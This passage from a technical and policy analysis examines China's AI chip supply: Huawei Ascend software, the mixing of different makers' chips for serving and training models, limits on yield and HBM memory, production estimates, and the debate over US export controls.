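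Analysts disagree about how mature Huawei's software has become. Shan and Patel called it "already mature and well developed" in October 2026, three months after Yu described a young system that needed constant repair. These descriptions can both be right, because Shan and Patel examined an Ascend 950 and code written by DeepSeek's own engineers, while Yu was a customer with older chips and a public plugin. AI Proem's *Part 2* cautions that running V4 on Huawei chips does not show that CANN has caught up with CUDA, and this caution is still reasonable for companies whose models differ from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on Ascends, which would test Huawei's software much harder than serving V4 did.

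### Chips that accept CUDA-style code

Moore Threads has tried to spare its customers much of the rewriting by building general-purpose GPUs with a software platform, MUSA, that closely follows CUDA's programming model. Engineers can convert much of their CUDA code and recompile it, whereas Ascend requires them to reorganise a kernel around its separate matrix and vector units. MUSA helps most when a company has a lot of its own CUDA code and few people to rewrite it.

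Familiar code can still run slowly on another maker's GPU, because a kernel written for an Nvidia chip is tuned to that chip's amount of fast memory and its balance between arithmetic and bandwidth, which differ on other GPUs. Moore Threads therefore also adapts TileLang to its chips. By V4's launch, its tests covered more than 95% of TileLang's operators, according to GMT8 Press' *Moore Thread TileLang-MUSA Day-0 supports DeepSeek-V4 all new TileKernels* (2026). Such tests mainly check whether operators give correct answers and reveal little about speed. A model that depends on an untested operator could also still fail.

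China's largest technology companies have mostly preferred custom AI chips to general-purpose GPUs (Cao, 2026, *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip*). They can afford the engineers to write new software and can spread that cost over far more chips than a smaller company could.

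## Can chips of different makes and ages share one job?

Two kinds of chip can share the work of answering a user, and Huawei already does this commercially with two generations of Ascend. Engineers have also trained single models on several makers' chips, in tests using up to about 2,400 chips, but the largest known training runs still use only one kind. The simplest way to use a mixed stock is to give each kind of chip its own jobs.

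### Separate jobs on separate chips

Several Chinese platforms assign whole jobs to different kinds of chip and make it easier to move models from one kind to another. Cunningham names SenseCore from the AI company SenseTime, DeepLink from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and HAMi vGPU and ModelHub X from the company Phancy. With such a platform, a company could test a model on Cambricon chips while it pre-trains the next one on Ascend chips.

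*H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DiTorch, a PyTorch extension in DeepLink that lets the same code run on different makers' chips after a one-line change. DiTorch defines more than 300 standard operators and passes each one to the chipmaker's own kernel, so every chip still needs good kernels.

Separate jobs exchange little data, so the pools can be in different buildings and use different networks. In reinforcement learning, for example, the pool that generates answers and the pool that updates the model exchange only finished answers and new weights. Sending the 1.6 trillion parameters of a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro in 8-bit form would take about two minutes over a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbps). However, no single job can use more chips than its pool contains.

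### Prefill on one chip, decode on another

The H20 generates answers well but reads prompts slowly, so a company with many H20s could gain by moving prompt reading, or prefill, to chips with faster arithmetic. The prefill chip must then send the prompt's KV cache to the chip that generates the answer. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache for an 8,000-token prompt at about 2 GB for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Sending it over a 100 Gbps link takes up to 0.2 seconds, or 10% to 15% of the prefill time. Engineers can hide much of this delay by sending each layer's part of the cache while the prefill chip works on the next layer.

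For a busy service, the link also has to keep up with the rate at which the prefill chips produce caches:

bandwidth needed = cache size ÷ time to read the prompt

Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University measured this for several models in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), using servers with eight H200s and prompts of 32,000 tokens. The last column shows their results multiplied by 64.

| Model | Layers with full attention | One server | 64 servers (512 chips) |
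|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | All | 60 Gbps | 3,800 Gbps |
| Qwen3-235B | All | 33 Gbps | 2,100 Gbps |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1 in 4 | 8.3 Gbps | 530 Gbps |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 1 in 6 | 4.7 Gbps | 300 Gbps |
| Ring-2.5-1T | 1 in 8 | 2.6 Gbps | 170 Gbps |

In the bottom three models, most layers keep only a small, fixed amount of information however long the prompt is. Ordinary Ethernet can carry their caches, even between data centres, while MiniMax-M2.5 needs a fast network of the kind normally found only within a single data centre. DeepSeek's compressed cache needs even less bandwidth. An Ascend 950DT running V4.1 Flash and reading 30,000 tokens per second would produce only about 0.2 Gbps of cache data.

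Splitting a request between two chips over a slow link can take longer than running it on one. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) models prefill on an A100 and decode on chips from the American company Groq, joined by 25 Gbps Ethernet. The transfer between them takes up to 0.21 milliseconds per prompt token, or about 1.7 seconds for an 8,000-token prompt. If the decode chip saved 5 milliseconds per output token, the answer would have to be longer than about 340 tokens to make up for that delay.

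Moonshot's study also estimates how much a company could gain by adding stronger chips to a stock of H20s. It compares 96 H20s with a mixture of 32 H200s and 64 H20s, both serving a model with a trillion parameters:

| Arrangement | Requests per second | Average wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 96 H20s | 2.11 | 4.4 s |
| H200s read every prompt, H20s write every answer | 2.45 | 1.7 s |
| H200s read only long prompts, H20s do the rest | 3.24 | 2.2 s |

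If the H200s process every prompt, they cannot keep up, and the H20s, which generate the responses, are idle about 60% of the time. The best arrangement sends the H200s only prompts with more than 19,400 new tokens, about half of the total, and handles 54% more requests than the H20s alone. Much of that gain comes from using more expensive chips, and at equal cost it falls to about 15%. The study calculated these results from measured chip speeds and did not run the whole system under live traffic.

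A mixed system is also harder to adjust when traffic changes. In a uniform cluster, the operator can switch any machine between prefill and decode. If one kind of chip can do only prefill, it sits idle whenever users send short prompts and ask for long answers. Moonshot reduces this problem by also using some of the H20s for prefill.

### When the two chips come from different makers

The H200 and H20 use the same software and number formats, which makes the hand-over easier. Chips from different makers often store the KV cache in different number formats and memory layouts. Wei and colleagues had to solve both problems when they used Tenstorrent chips for prefill and an Nvidia A100 for decode. The Tenstorrent chips store the cache as 8-bit numbers in square tiles, while the A100's attention software requires 16-bit numbers in rows.

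The team sent the cache's 8-bit numbers unchanged and had the A100 convert them as it read them for attention. This took about 1.5 milliseconds per request, compared with 72 milliseconds for a simple conversion program. Converting the cache before sending it would have doubled the amount of data on the network, and converting it in a separate step on arrival would have taken up memory bandwidth that the A100 needs for decode.

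With four Tenstorrent chips and one A100, the system answered roughly two to three times as many requests on time as two A100s did, for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. It did worse than the two A100s with a 4-billion-parameter model, answering 24 requests per second against 45.6, because a single A100 processes short prompts for a small model very quickly. Splitting requests between the chips also didn't always help much. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the system handled only 1.1 times as many requests as an idealised scheduler that used the same chips but sent each whole request to one kind.

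Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HAWK*, used the same two makers' chips in the opposite roles, with A100s for prefill and Tenstorrent chips for decode. Their system came within 8% of an all-A100 system's performance and produced up to twice as much per dollar. Sending the cache directly between the chips was 25 times as fast as copying it through the servers' main memory.

The two studies measured similar speeds, though they seem to disagree about which chip should read the prompts. Park and colleagues found that A100s read prompts 2.5 times as fast as the same number of Tenstorrent chips. In Wei and colleagues' test, four Tenstorrent chips together were about a third faster than one A100, so each ran at about a third of the A100's speed. A Tenstorrent chip costs about a tenth as much as an A100, so a company can afford several of them for either phase. The best division of work therefore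 depends on prices and on how many of each chip a company has, as well as on what each chip does best.

There is less evidence for Chinese chips. In *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (2025), Chen, Shi and colleagues at the Chinese equipment maker ZTE combined GPUs from two unnamed makers. The decode chip had 80 GB of memory and a speed of 312 trillion operations per second, the same as Nvidia's A100 and A800. The prefill chip was faster but had only 32 GB. Together they produced 17% to 30% more output than the 80 GB type did when it handled both phases. The team had few chips, so it tested only a 7-billion-parameter model.

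Huawei has gone furthest in mixing different chips in a commercial service, but it mixes only its own. Its cloud service runs prefill on both the older Ascend 910B and the 910C, and decode only on 910Cs in its superpods, according to Huawei's *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). Decode benefits most from the fast links inside a superpod, so prefill is a good use for the older chips. The service runs models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and others this way.

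For many Chinese companies, the most useful pair would probably be an Ascend for prefill and an H20 for decode. The Ascend 910C has about five times the H20's 16-bit arithmetic speed, while the H20 has more memory bandwidth. None of these studies tested that pair, and an operator would have to solve the same format problems as Wei and colleagues did.

### One training run on fast and slow chips

Training is harder to divide because all the chips have to finish each step together. Suppose a model has 12 layers, and two chips train it as a pipeline. The first chip runs the early layers on one small batch of text while the second runs the later layers on the previous batch. The fast chip needs 1 millisecond per layer and the slow chip needs 2. Each layer takes up 9 GB of memory, including the optimiser's values and intermediate results.

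| Layers on the fast and slow chips | Time on each chip | A batch finishes every | Fast chip idle | Memory needed on the fast chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 ms and 12 ms | 12 ms | 50% | 54 GB |
| 7 and 5 | 7 ms and 10 ms | 10 ms | 30% | 63 GB |
| 8 and 4 | 8 ms and 8 ms | 8 ms | 0% | 72 GB |

If both chips get the same number of layers, the fast chip is idle half the time. With enough memory, it could run all 12 layers alone in the same 12 milliseconds, so the slow chip adds memory but no speed. Giving the fast chip twice as many layers as the slow one keeps both busy and makes training 1.5 times as fast. But if the fast chip has 64 GB of memory, it can hold only seven layers, and training is only 1.2 times as fast. Recalculating intermediate results, as Meituan did for LongCat, would save memory but take extra time.

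*ETH* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gets around this limit by dividing the data unevenly as well as the layers. In the example, two fast chips could form one pipeline and two slow chips another, each pipeline with a full copy of the model. If the fast pipeline receives eight batches and the slow one four, both finish after about 48 milliseconds. Each chip holds only six layers, and the fast pipeline's longer queue needs no extra memory because a pipeline works through its batches a few at a time.

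Dividing data can also balance the work more finely than dividing layers. A 40-layer model on eight pipeline stages has five layers per stage, so moving one layer changes a stage's work by 20%. The team's main tests used 1,024 text sequences per step, which the software can divide into much smaller portions. However, dividing data requires extra communication, because the pipelines must combine their gradients after every step, even if they have split the model differently.

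Yu and colleagues compared ETH with HexiScale and Metis, two earlier systems that balance fast and slow chips mainly by moving layers. When the earlier systems trained a 175-billion-parameter model, the slowest chip took almost twice as long as the fastest, leaving up to 32% of the computing power idle. Without memory limits, the gap would have been about 10%. The table shows ETH's training speed relative to theirs on the same models.

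| Chips in the cluster | Compared with HexiScale | Compared with Metis |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B2 and 910B3 | 1.36 to 1.55 | 1.20 to 1.40 |
| Ascend 910B2 and 910B4 | 1.42 to 2.00 | 1.32 to 1.84 |
| Ascend 910B3 and 910B4 | 1.63 to 1.82 | 1.22 to 1.64 |
| Nvidia A100 and RTX 3090 | 1.67 to 1.95 | 1.41 to 1.73 |

The Ascend tests used up to 1,024 chips. The Nvidia tests used models of up to 13 billion parameters and combined a data-centre chip with a gaming card. Every cluster mixed versions or generations of one maker's chips, so none of the tests combined Huawei's chips with Nvidia's.

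The gains are also measured against other ways of running a mixed cluster, not against a uniform cluster. With very small batches of four sequences per step, performance is only 1.02 to 1.10 times that of the alternatives. ETH does not yet support splitting a model's experts across chips, which leading Chinese developers need for their largest models.

Slow links between clusters are another obstacle. *Poseidon* (2026) describes a similar planning system for the same three Ascend versions. Its chips exchange data at 1,400 Gbps within a server but only 75 Gbps between clusters, so a planner has to keep the heaviest exchanges within a server and send as little as possible between clusters.

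### Runs that mix makers

Chips from different makers also use different communication libraries, so engineers need software to connect them. Tang and colleagues join different kinds of chip in a pipeline, because neighbouring stages only pass intermediate results to each other. Each stage contains only one kind of chip, so its chips can use their maker's own library for the more complicated exchanges.

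They trained a model with 100 billion parameters on four unnamed kinds of chip. *HAPMoE* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), *HetCCL* (2026) and *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) report smaller tests.

| Test | Hardware | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1,024 chips, 256 of each kind | 100 billion parameters | 77% or 104% of the separate clusters' combined speed, depending on batch size |
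| Fan and colleagues | 16 Nvidia H800s and 16 Ascend 910Bs | 122 billion parameters, mixture of experts | Dividing the work evenly cut throughput by 38% |
| *HetCCL* | One Nvidia A800 server and one from another maker | 8 billion parameters | Each step took 7.6% longer than on two A800 servers |
| *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* | AMD and Nvidia chips | 8 billion parameters | Up to 98% of the throughput of a uniform Nvidia system |

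A mixed cluster can exceed 100% efficiency because different chips can make up for each other's weaknesses. One of Tang and colleagues' chips was fast but short of memory, so on its own it had to recalculate intermediate results. In the mixed cluster, a chip with more memory handled the early stages, which need the most memory, so the faster chip no longer had to recalculate. Efficiency was highest when the batch size grew with the cluster, and fell to 77% when the batch size was fixed at 2 million tokens.

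The tests compare the mixed cluster's speed with the combined speed of four separate clusters, some of which were slow. The best of the four chips processed about 144 tokens per second on its own, while the mixed cluster averaged about 111 per chip even in the 104% test. A company that could buy 1,024 units of the best chip would therefore probably prefer a uniform cluster.

Throughput also grew more slowly than the number of servers in the *HetCCL* tests. Moving from two A800 servers to four mixed ones raised throughput by 56%, and doubling again to eight added up to 51%, so four times as many servers gave at most 2.4 times the throughput. Uniform clusters also lose some efficiency as they grow, so mixing chips does not account for all of this loss.

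### Why the largest runs use one kind of chip

Operators can reliably run separate jobs on separate chips, or split a request between chips from the same maker. Splitting requests between chips from different makers works in small systems and looks promising for models with small caches. Training a model on chips from different makers is still experimental, and a company has to give up a lot to try it on its main model.

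Adding a weaker pool to a training run speeds it up only if:

efficiency of the mixed cluster × (strong pool + weak pool) > strong pool

Suppose the strong pool can do 1,000 units of training work a day and the weak pool 500. The mixed cluster must reach 67% efficiency to match the strong pool alone. At Tang and colleagues' lower figure of 77%, the run would go about 15% faster, but the company would lose all the other work the weak pool could have done, such as serving users. At 104%, the run would go 56% faster, which could justify that loss for a company that urgently needs a larger run.

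Mixing chips also makes faults harder to find. Meituan's method of finding faulty chips depends on exactly repeatable results, but different makers' chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so their results rarely match. In Tang and colleagues' tests with a smaller model, the training error differed from that on an A100 by an average of 0.4% to 1.2%, depending on the chip. That difference is acceptable for training, but it could hide a small hardware fault.

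Failures can also upset the balance between fast and slow chips. Fan and colleagues' software finds a plan in under a minute, but it cannot yet change the plan during training if chips drop out. The team also warns that larger clusters may have more network congestion than it saw in its tests with 32 chips.

Cunningham expects companies to keep large, uniform Ascend clusters for their main training runs and use other Chinese chips for experiments, fine-tuning and inference. That arrangement uses nearly all of a company's chips without making its most expensive job depend on the slowest ones.

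## How many usable chips can China make?

Memory is the main limit on how many Ascend chips Huawei can supply in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascends this year, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

### From wafer to finished chip

Huawei designs its own chips but now depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make them. A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It prints many copies of a processor on a round silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into individual dies. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the best machines for printing circuits, which limits it to 5- to 7-nanometre-class processes. A smaller number means that more transistors fit into the same area. SMIC's best mass-production process fits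 about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the one that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

Some dies don't work. The share that do is the yield, which falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls as dies get larger, starting with a 137 mm² phone chip and an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, the yield would be about 18% for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C and about 35% for the 400 mm² dies in the newer Ascend 950. Epoch thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to raise yields. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman cited reports that SMIC's yields at 7 nanometres were below 50%, while TSMC's were 90%.

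An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers build by stacking memory dies. A packaging company then mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a densely wired base. A failure at this step may also ruin the good parts in the package. Large jobs also need switches and optical links to connect the finished chips.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT has two processor dies and four memory stacks, so:

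finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 4)

Suppose SMIC makes 1,000 wafers for this chip. About 143 dies of 400 mm² fit on each wafer, and at a yield of 35% about 50 of them work. That gives 50,000 good dies, enough for 25,000 chips with two dies each. If each chip also needs four memory stacks and Huawei has only 40,000, it can assemble 10,000 chips. If 80% of those survive packaging, Huawei ends up with 8,000 usable chips.

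| Change | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Twice as many wafers | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Half the die yield | 12,500 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Twice as many memory stacks | 25,000 | 20,000 | 16,000 |
| Four times as many memory stacks | 25,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Packaging yield of 90% | 25,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

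While memory is the scarcest part, making more processor wafers does not increase the number of usable chips, and even a much worse yield does not reduce it. With four times the memory, the processor dies become the limit.

Huawei's situation looks like the top row. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC could make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million chips of the 950 series in 2026. At 50 good dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 80%, those chips would need about 54,000 wafers, which is less than SMIC's estimated monthly capacity for that year.

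SMIC may still not have enough wafers for everyone. It makes phone chips and other companies' AI chips in the same factories, and the 950 needs its newest process, which probably runs on only some of its production lines. AsiaOne reported in December 2026 that SMIC has faced limits on expanding its output.

### Where the memory comes from

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. SemiAnalysis expects it to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch assumes that it takes five months to get from a memory wafer to a finished Ascend, which means much of the increase in 2026 will come too late for that year's chips. On that basis, Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000 Ascends in 2026.

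Most of the HBM in earlier Ascends was foreign. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before US controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. It then subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025, allowing for packages that failed. A 910B takes four of these stacks and a 910C takes eight:

stacks used = (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million

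910Cs still possible = (10.4 million − 7.6 million) ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000

Epoch raises this to 430,000 to allow for smuggled memory. It infers the smuggling from revenue jumps at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls the result highly speculative. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Many of the processor dies were foreign as well. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Blablová and Rahman put the number at more than 2 million. TSMC had officially made such chips for Sophgo, another Chinese company, and stopped supplying it after the dies turned up in Huawei's products.

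Those TSMC dies make Huawei's past output a poor guide to how many chips China can make alone. By Epoch's counts, the Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025 contained about 1.9 million dies. Huawei would have needed about 2.4 million to allow for packaging losses, and TSMC's dies could in principle have covered that whole amount. SMIC certainly made some Ascend dies, but nobody outside the companies knows how many.

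The memory shortage probably explains why Huawei makes the Ascend 950 in two versions. The 950DT uses the scarce HBM, while the 950PR probably uses LPDDR, a slower memory that CXMT already makes in volume. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C.

### Counting the chips

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. Epoch AI compares several in its notes on chip sales, and McGuire cites others.

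| Who made the estimate | Ascends made in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (all Chinese AI chips) |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| Bernstein | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI, drawing mainly on SemiAnalysis | 800,000 |

The Commerce Department may have counted only chips with no foreign parts, which would explain its low figure. Shipments reported since then best fit the highest estimates. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, Huawei shipped more than 812,000 AI chips in 2025, about half the total from Chinese suppliers. Alibaba's T-Head shipped 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped about 116,000 each. The article doesn't say who counted them, but Cambricon's annual report lists a similar number, 117,436 chips sold, about 110,000 of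 them for data centres by Epoch's estimate.

Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 consists of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs, 80,000 of them with smuggled HBM. The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations, but it is less certain than that agreement suggests. The 950PR figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, and the other two figures come from assumptions about memory.

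Forecasts for the whole industry are harder to compare. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* predicts that Chinese suppliers will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, with Huawei supplying over half. That growth rate implies about 900,000 in 2025, but reported shipments were about 1.6 million, so DIGITIMES must be counting fewer kinds of chip.

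Estimates of market share also conflict. In December 2025, TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* gives Huawei alone 60%. The two figures are compatible only if they use different definitions of the market or if Nvidia's sales have fallen much further than TrendForce expected.

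Company targets deserve more caution. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, more than four times as many as it sold last year. Meeting that target depends on its foundry's capacity and yields, and on finding enough HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*. Cambricon competes with Huawei for HBM and for capacity at SMIC, which makes chips for both companies.

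### The gap with Nvidia

McGuire compared the product roadmaps that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's by TPP, the measure of computing power in US export rules, and McGuire expected the gap to reach seventeen times in the second half of 2027. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the total computing power it produced would equal 4% of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second. McGuire was arguing against selling the H200 to China, but based the calculation on the companies' own specifications.

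Blablová and Rahman had described a narrowing gap only five months earlier. They found that Chinese chips had gone from about a tenth of the speed of Western ones in 2018 to a third in 2025, and that their memory bandwidth was growing by 24% a year, compared with 13% elsewhere. The two analyses differ mostly because Blablová and Rahman compared 16-bit speeds, while TPP also counts Nvidia's very fast 4-bit arithmetic, which the 910C lacks. They also thought that manufacturing and software would keep China behind, and named the controls on HBM as an obstacle. They and McGuire therefore agree that good designs will not be enough if China cannot make the chips in volume.

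McGuire also noticed that both chips on Huawei's 2026 roadmap, the 950PR and the 950DT, have a lower TPP than the 910C, at about 8,000 compared with about 12,500. McGuire suggested that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips, which fits Epoch's view that Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield. But the 950DT isn't worse at every job, since it supports FP8 and reads memory 25% faster than the 910C.

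McGuire forecast that Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025 in the central case and 800,000 in the "very aggressive" case. Reported shipments matched the aggressive case. For 2026, Epoch's figure of 1.5 million is halfway between McGuire's two cases of 1 million and 2 million. McGuire seems to have underestimated how long Huawei could keep making chips with foreign parts, but was about right on its share of computing power.

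China still trails the West in memory bandwidth, though Blablová and Rahman thought its next generation of chips might catch up. The 950DT reaches 4 TB/s, while Nvidia's B300 reaches 8 TB/s and Rubin reaches 22 TB/s.

The seventeenfold speed gap between Nvidia's Rubin and Huawei's Ascend 950 is plausible for most of 2027. Epoch puts it at 17.5, based on 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for Rubin and 2 quadrillion for the 950. The Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027, should be twice as fast as the 950, which would cut Rubin's lead to about nine times. After that, the gap depends on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which Epoch expects to be between 9 and 18 times as fast as the 960. The largest Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly been delayed to 2028.

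Epoch also expects the main constraint to change. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers. Epoch expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but by then Nvidia's chips will do nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would still produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

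### Foreign foundries after November 2026

The US rule of November 2026 restricted remote access and also made it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign foundries. Under existing US rules, foundries and packaging companies already had to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted data-centre processor unless its designer had official approval. A foundry could overcome that presumption in several ways, but the new rule leaves fewer of them for designers based in China or owned by Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explains.

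TSMC had been using one of these ways, checking a Chinese design's computing power and other properties and making the chip without an individual US licence if the design fell outside the controls. Since 19 November it can no longer do this for the Chinese customers covered by the rule, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC had ordered a stop to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a licence. It will generally still make 28- and 40-nanometre chips, but only if they use neither HBM nor advanced packaging, which rules out a competitive AI accelerator. TSMC said it would comply with the rule and declined to comment on market rumours.

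TSMC also checks customers' owners, packaging companies and shipping routes more closely, including for orders from subsidiaries outside China. These checks would make it harder to repeat the Sophgo orders. The 16-nanometre limit also affects companies outside AI, because phone, television and car chips use the same processes (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

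The rule probably has little direct effect on Huawei, because it had already lost TSMC as a supplier. Other designers have more to lose. One person told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip companies still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process before 19 November, though Reuters could not verify how. Nobody has published how many chips they were getting. Any company that moves to SMIC will compete with Huawei and Cambricon for wafers.

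Demand is also rising. AsiaOne reports that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. At Epoch's assumed price of about $20,000 per 950DT, 15 billion yuan would buy about 112,000 of them, over a third of this year's estimated production. AsiaOne's sources say that Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand.

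### Chips for serving and chips for training

The number of chips is a poor measure of what they can do, so the table uses the chips' specifications to convert Epoch's estimate for 2026 into H100-equivalents, first by arithmetic speed and then by memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Units | Arithmetic, in H100s | Memory bandwidth, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
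| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | 410,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 160,000 | 380,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 1,150,000 |

The 950PR makes up half of the units but provides less than a third of the memory bandwidth, while the 950DT provides a third of the bandwidth with about a fifth of the units. A shortage of HBM therefore hurts generating answers more than any other task.

A company can serve models from chips in many places, so it can add up their memory bandwidth. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch estimates Huawei's total memory bandwidth at 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028, about three times the equivalent figure for computing power.

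Training depends on how much computing power a company can put in one well-connected cluster. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, built from 910Bs and 910Cs, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest American site, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. On paper, it is still about three times that of the 50,000 950DTs that Cunningham modelled for a training run on the scale of Kimi K3.

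Huawei also plans superpods of 8,192 chips, but their network is weaker than its advertised speed suggests. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into the network, slightly more than an Nvidia Blackwell chip can send to the others in its rack. But all 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can use their full speed at once, while data going to a distant chip in Huawei's superpod has to pass through several layers of shared links, which can become congested. Engineers can avoid much of this congestion by keeping heavy traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well that works.

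Total output matters for training mainly because it determines how many chips one developer can get. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman pointed out that dozens of Chinese developers were sharing the supply. A K3-scale project needs 50,000 to 100,000 950DTs, which is 16% to 31% of the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

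## How far does substitution offset the export limits?

Chinese companies now serve many of their users on domestic chips, but they still pre-train most of their best models on Nvidia's. Analysts largely accept both facts but disagree about the effects of the export limits. Some think the limits are working. Others think they direct money to Nvidia's future competitors, or that they now mostly make Chinese models slower and more expensive to develop. The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips has begun to test all of these views.

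### The case that the limits work

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that computing power is the only part of AI where the United States has a significant lead, and that China is equal or ahead in data, researchers, algorithms, applications and electricity. Limits on chips therefore target China's one real weakness. Even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, it would still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

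DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in the paper that accompanied its V3.2 model. Its view deserves some weight because few developers use computing power more efficiently. American cloud companies also invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, and Goldman Sachs expects the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire attributes this gap mainly to the shortage of chips, although American companies may also invest more because they earn more from AI.

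Supporters of the limits can also note that some of the most impressive Chinese models needed Nvidia chips. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips rented abroad were decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3. K3 is therefore better evidence of a gap in the controls than of domestic chips replacing Nvidia's.

Smuggling may have widened that gap. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Some difference is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first sent them. The category also includes ordinary servers. But servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged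 $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips, though the trade figures cannot show how many. If the total is roughly right, Chinese developers have had far more Nvidia hardware than they have disclosed, and domestic chips have contributed less to their progress than those disclosures imply.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wants to close the remaining gaps in the export limits. "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," he wrote in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the limits hold back, so it has a commercial interest in them.

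### The case that the limits backfire

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the limits give Huawei a protected market. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December, he said Huawei could use that market to expand its scale, technologies and standards, and compared the danger to what happened with 5G phone networks. The first principle in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), made to a Senate committee two days later, is that America benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

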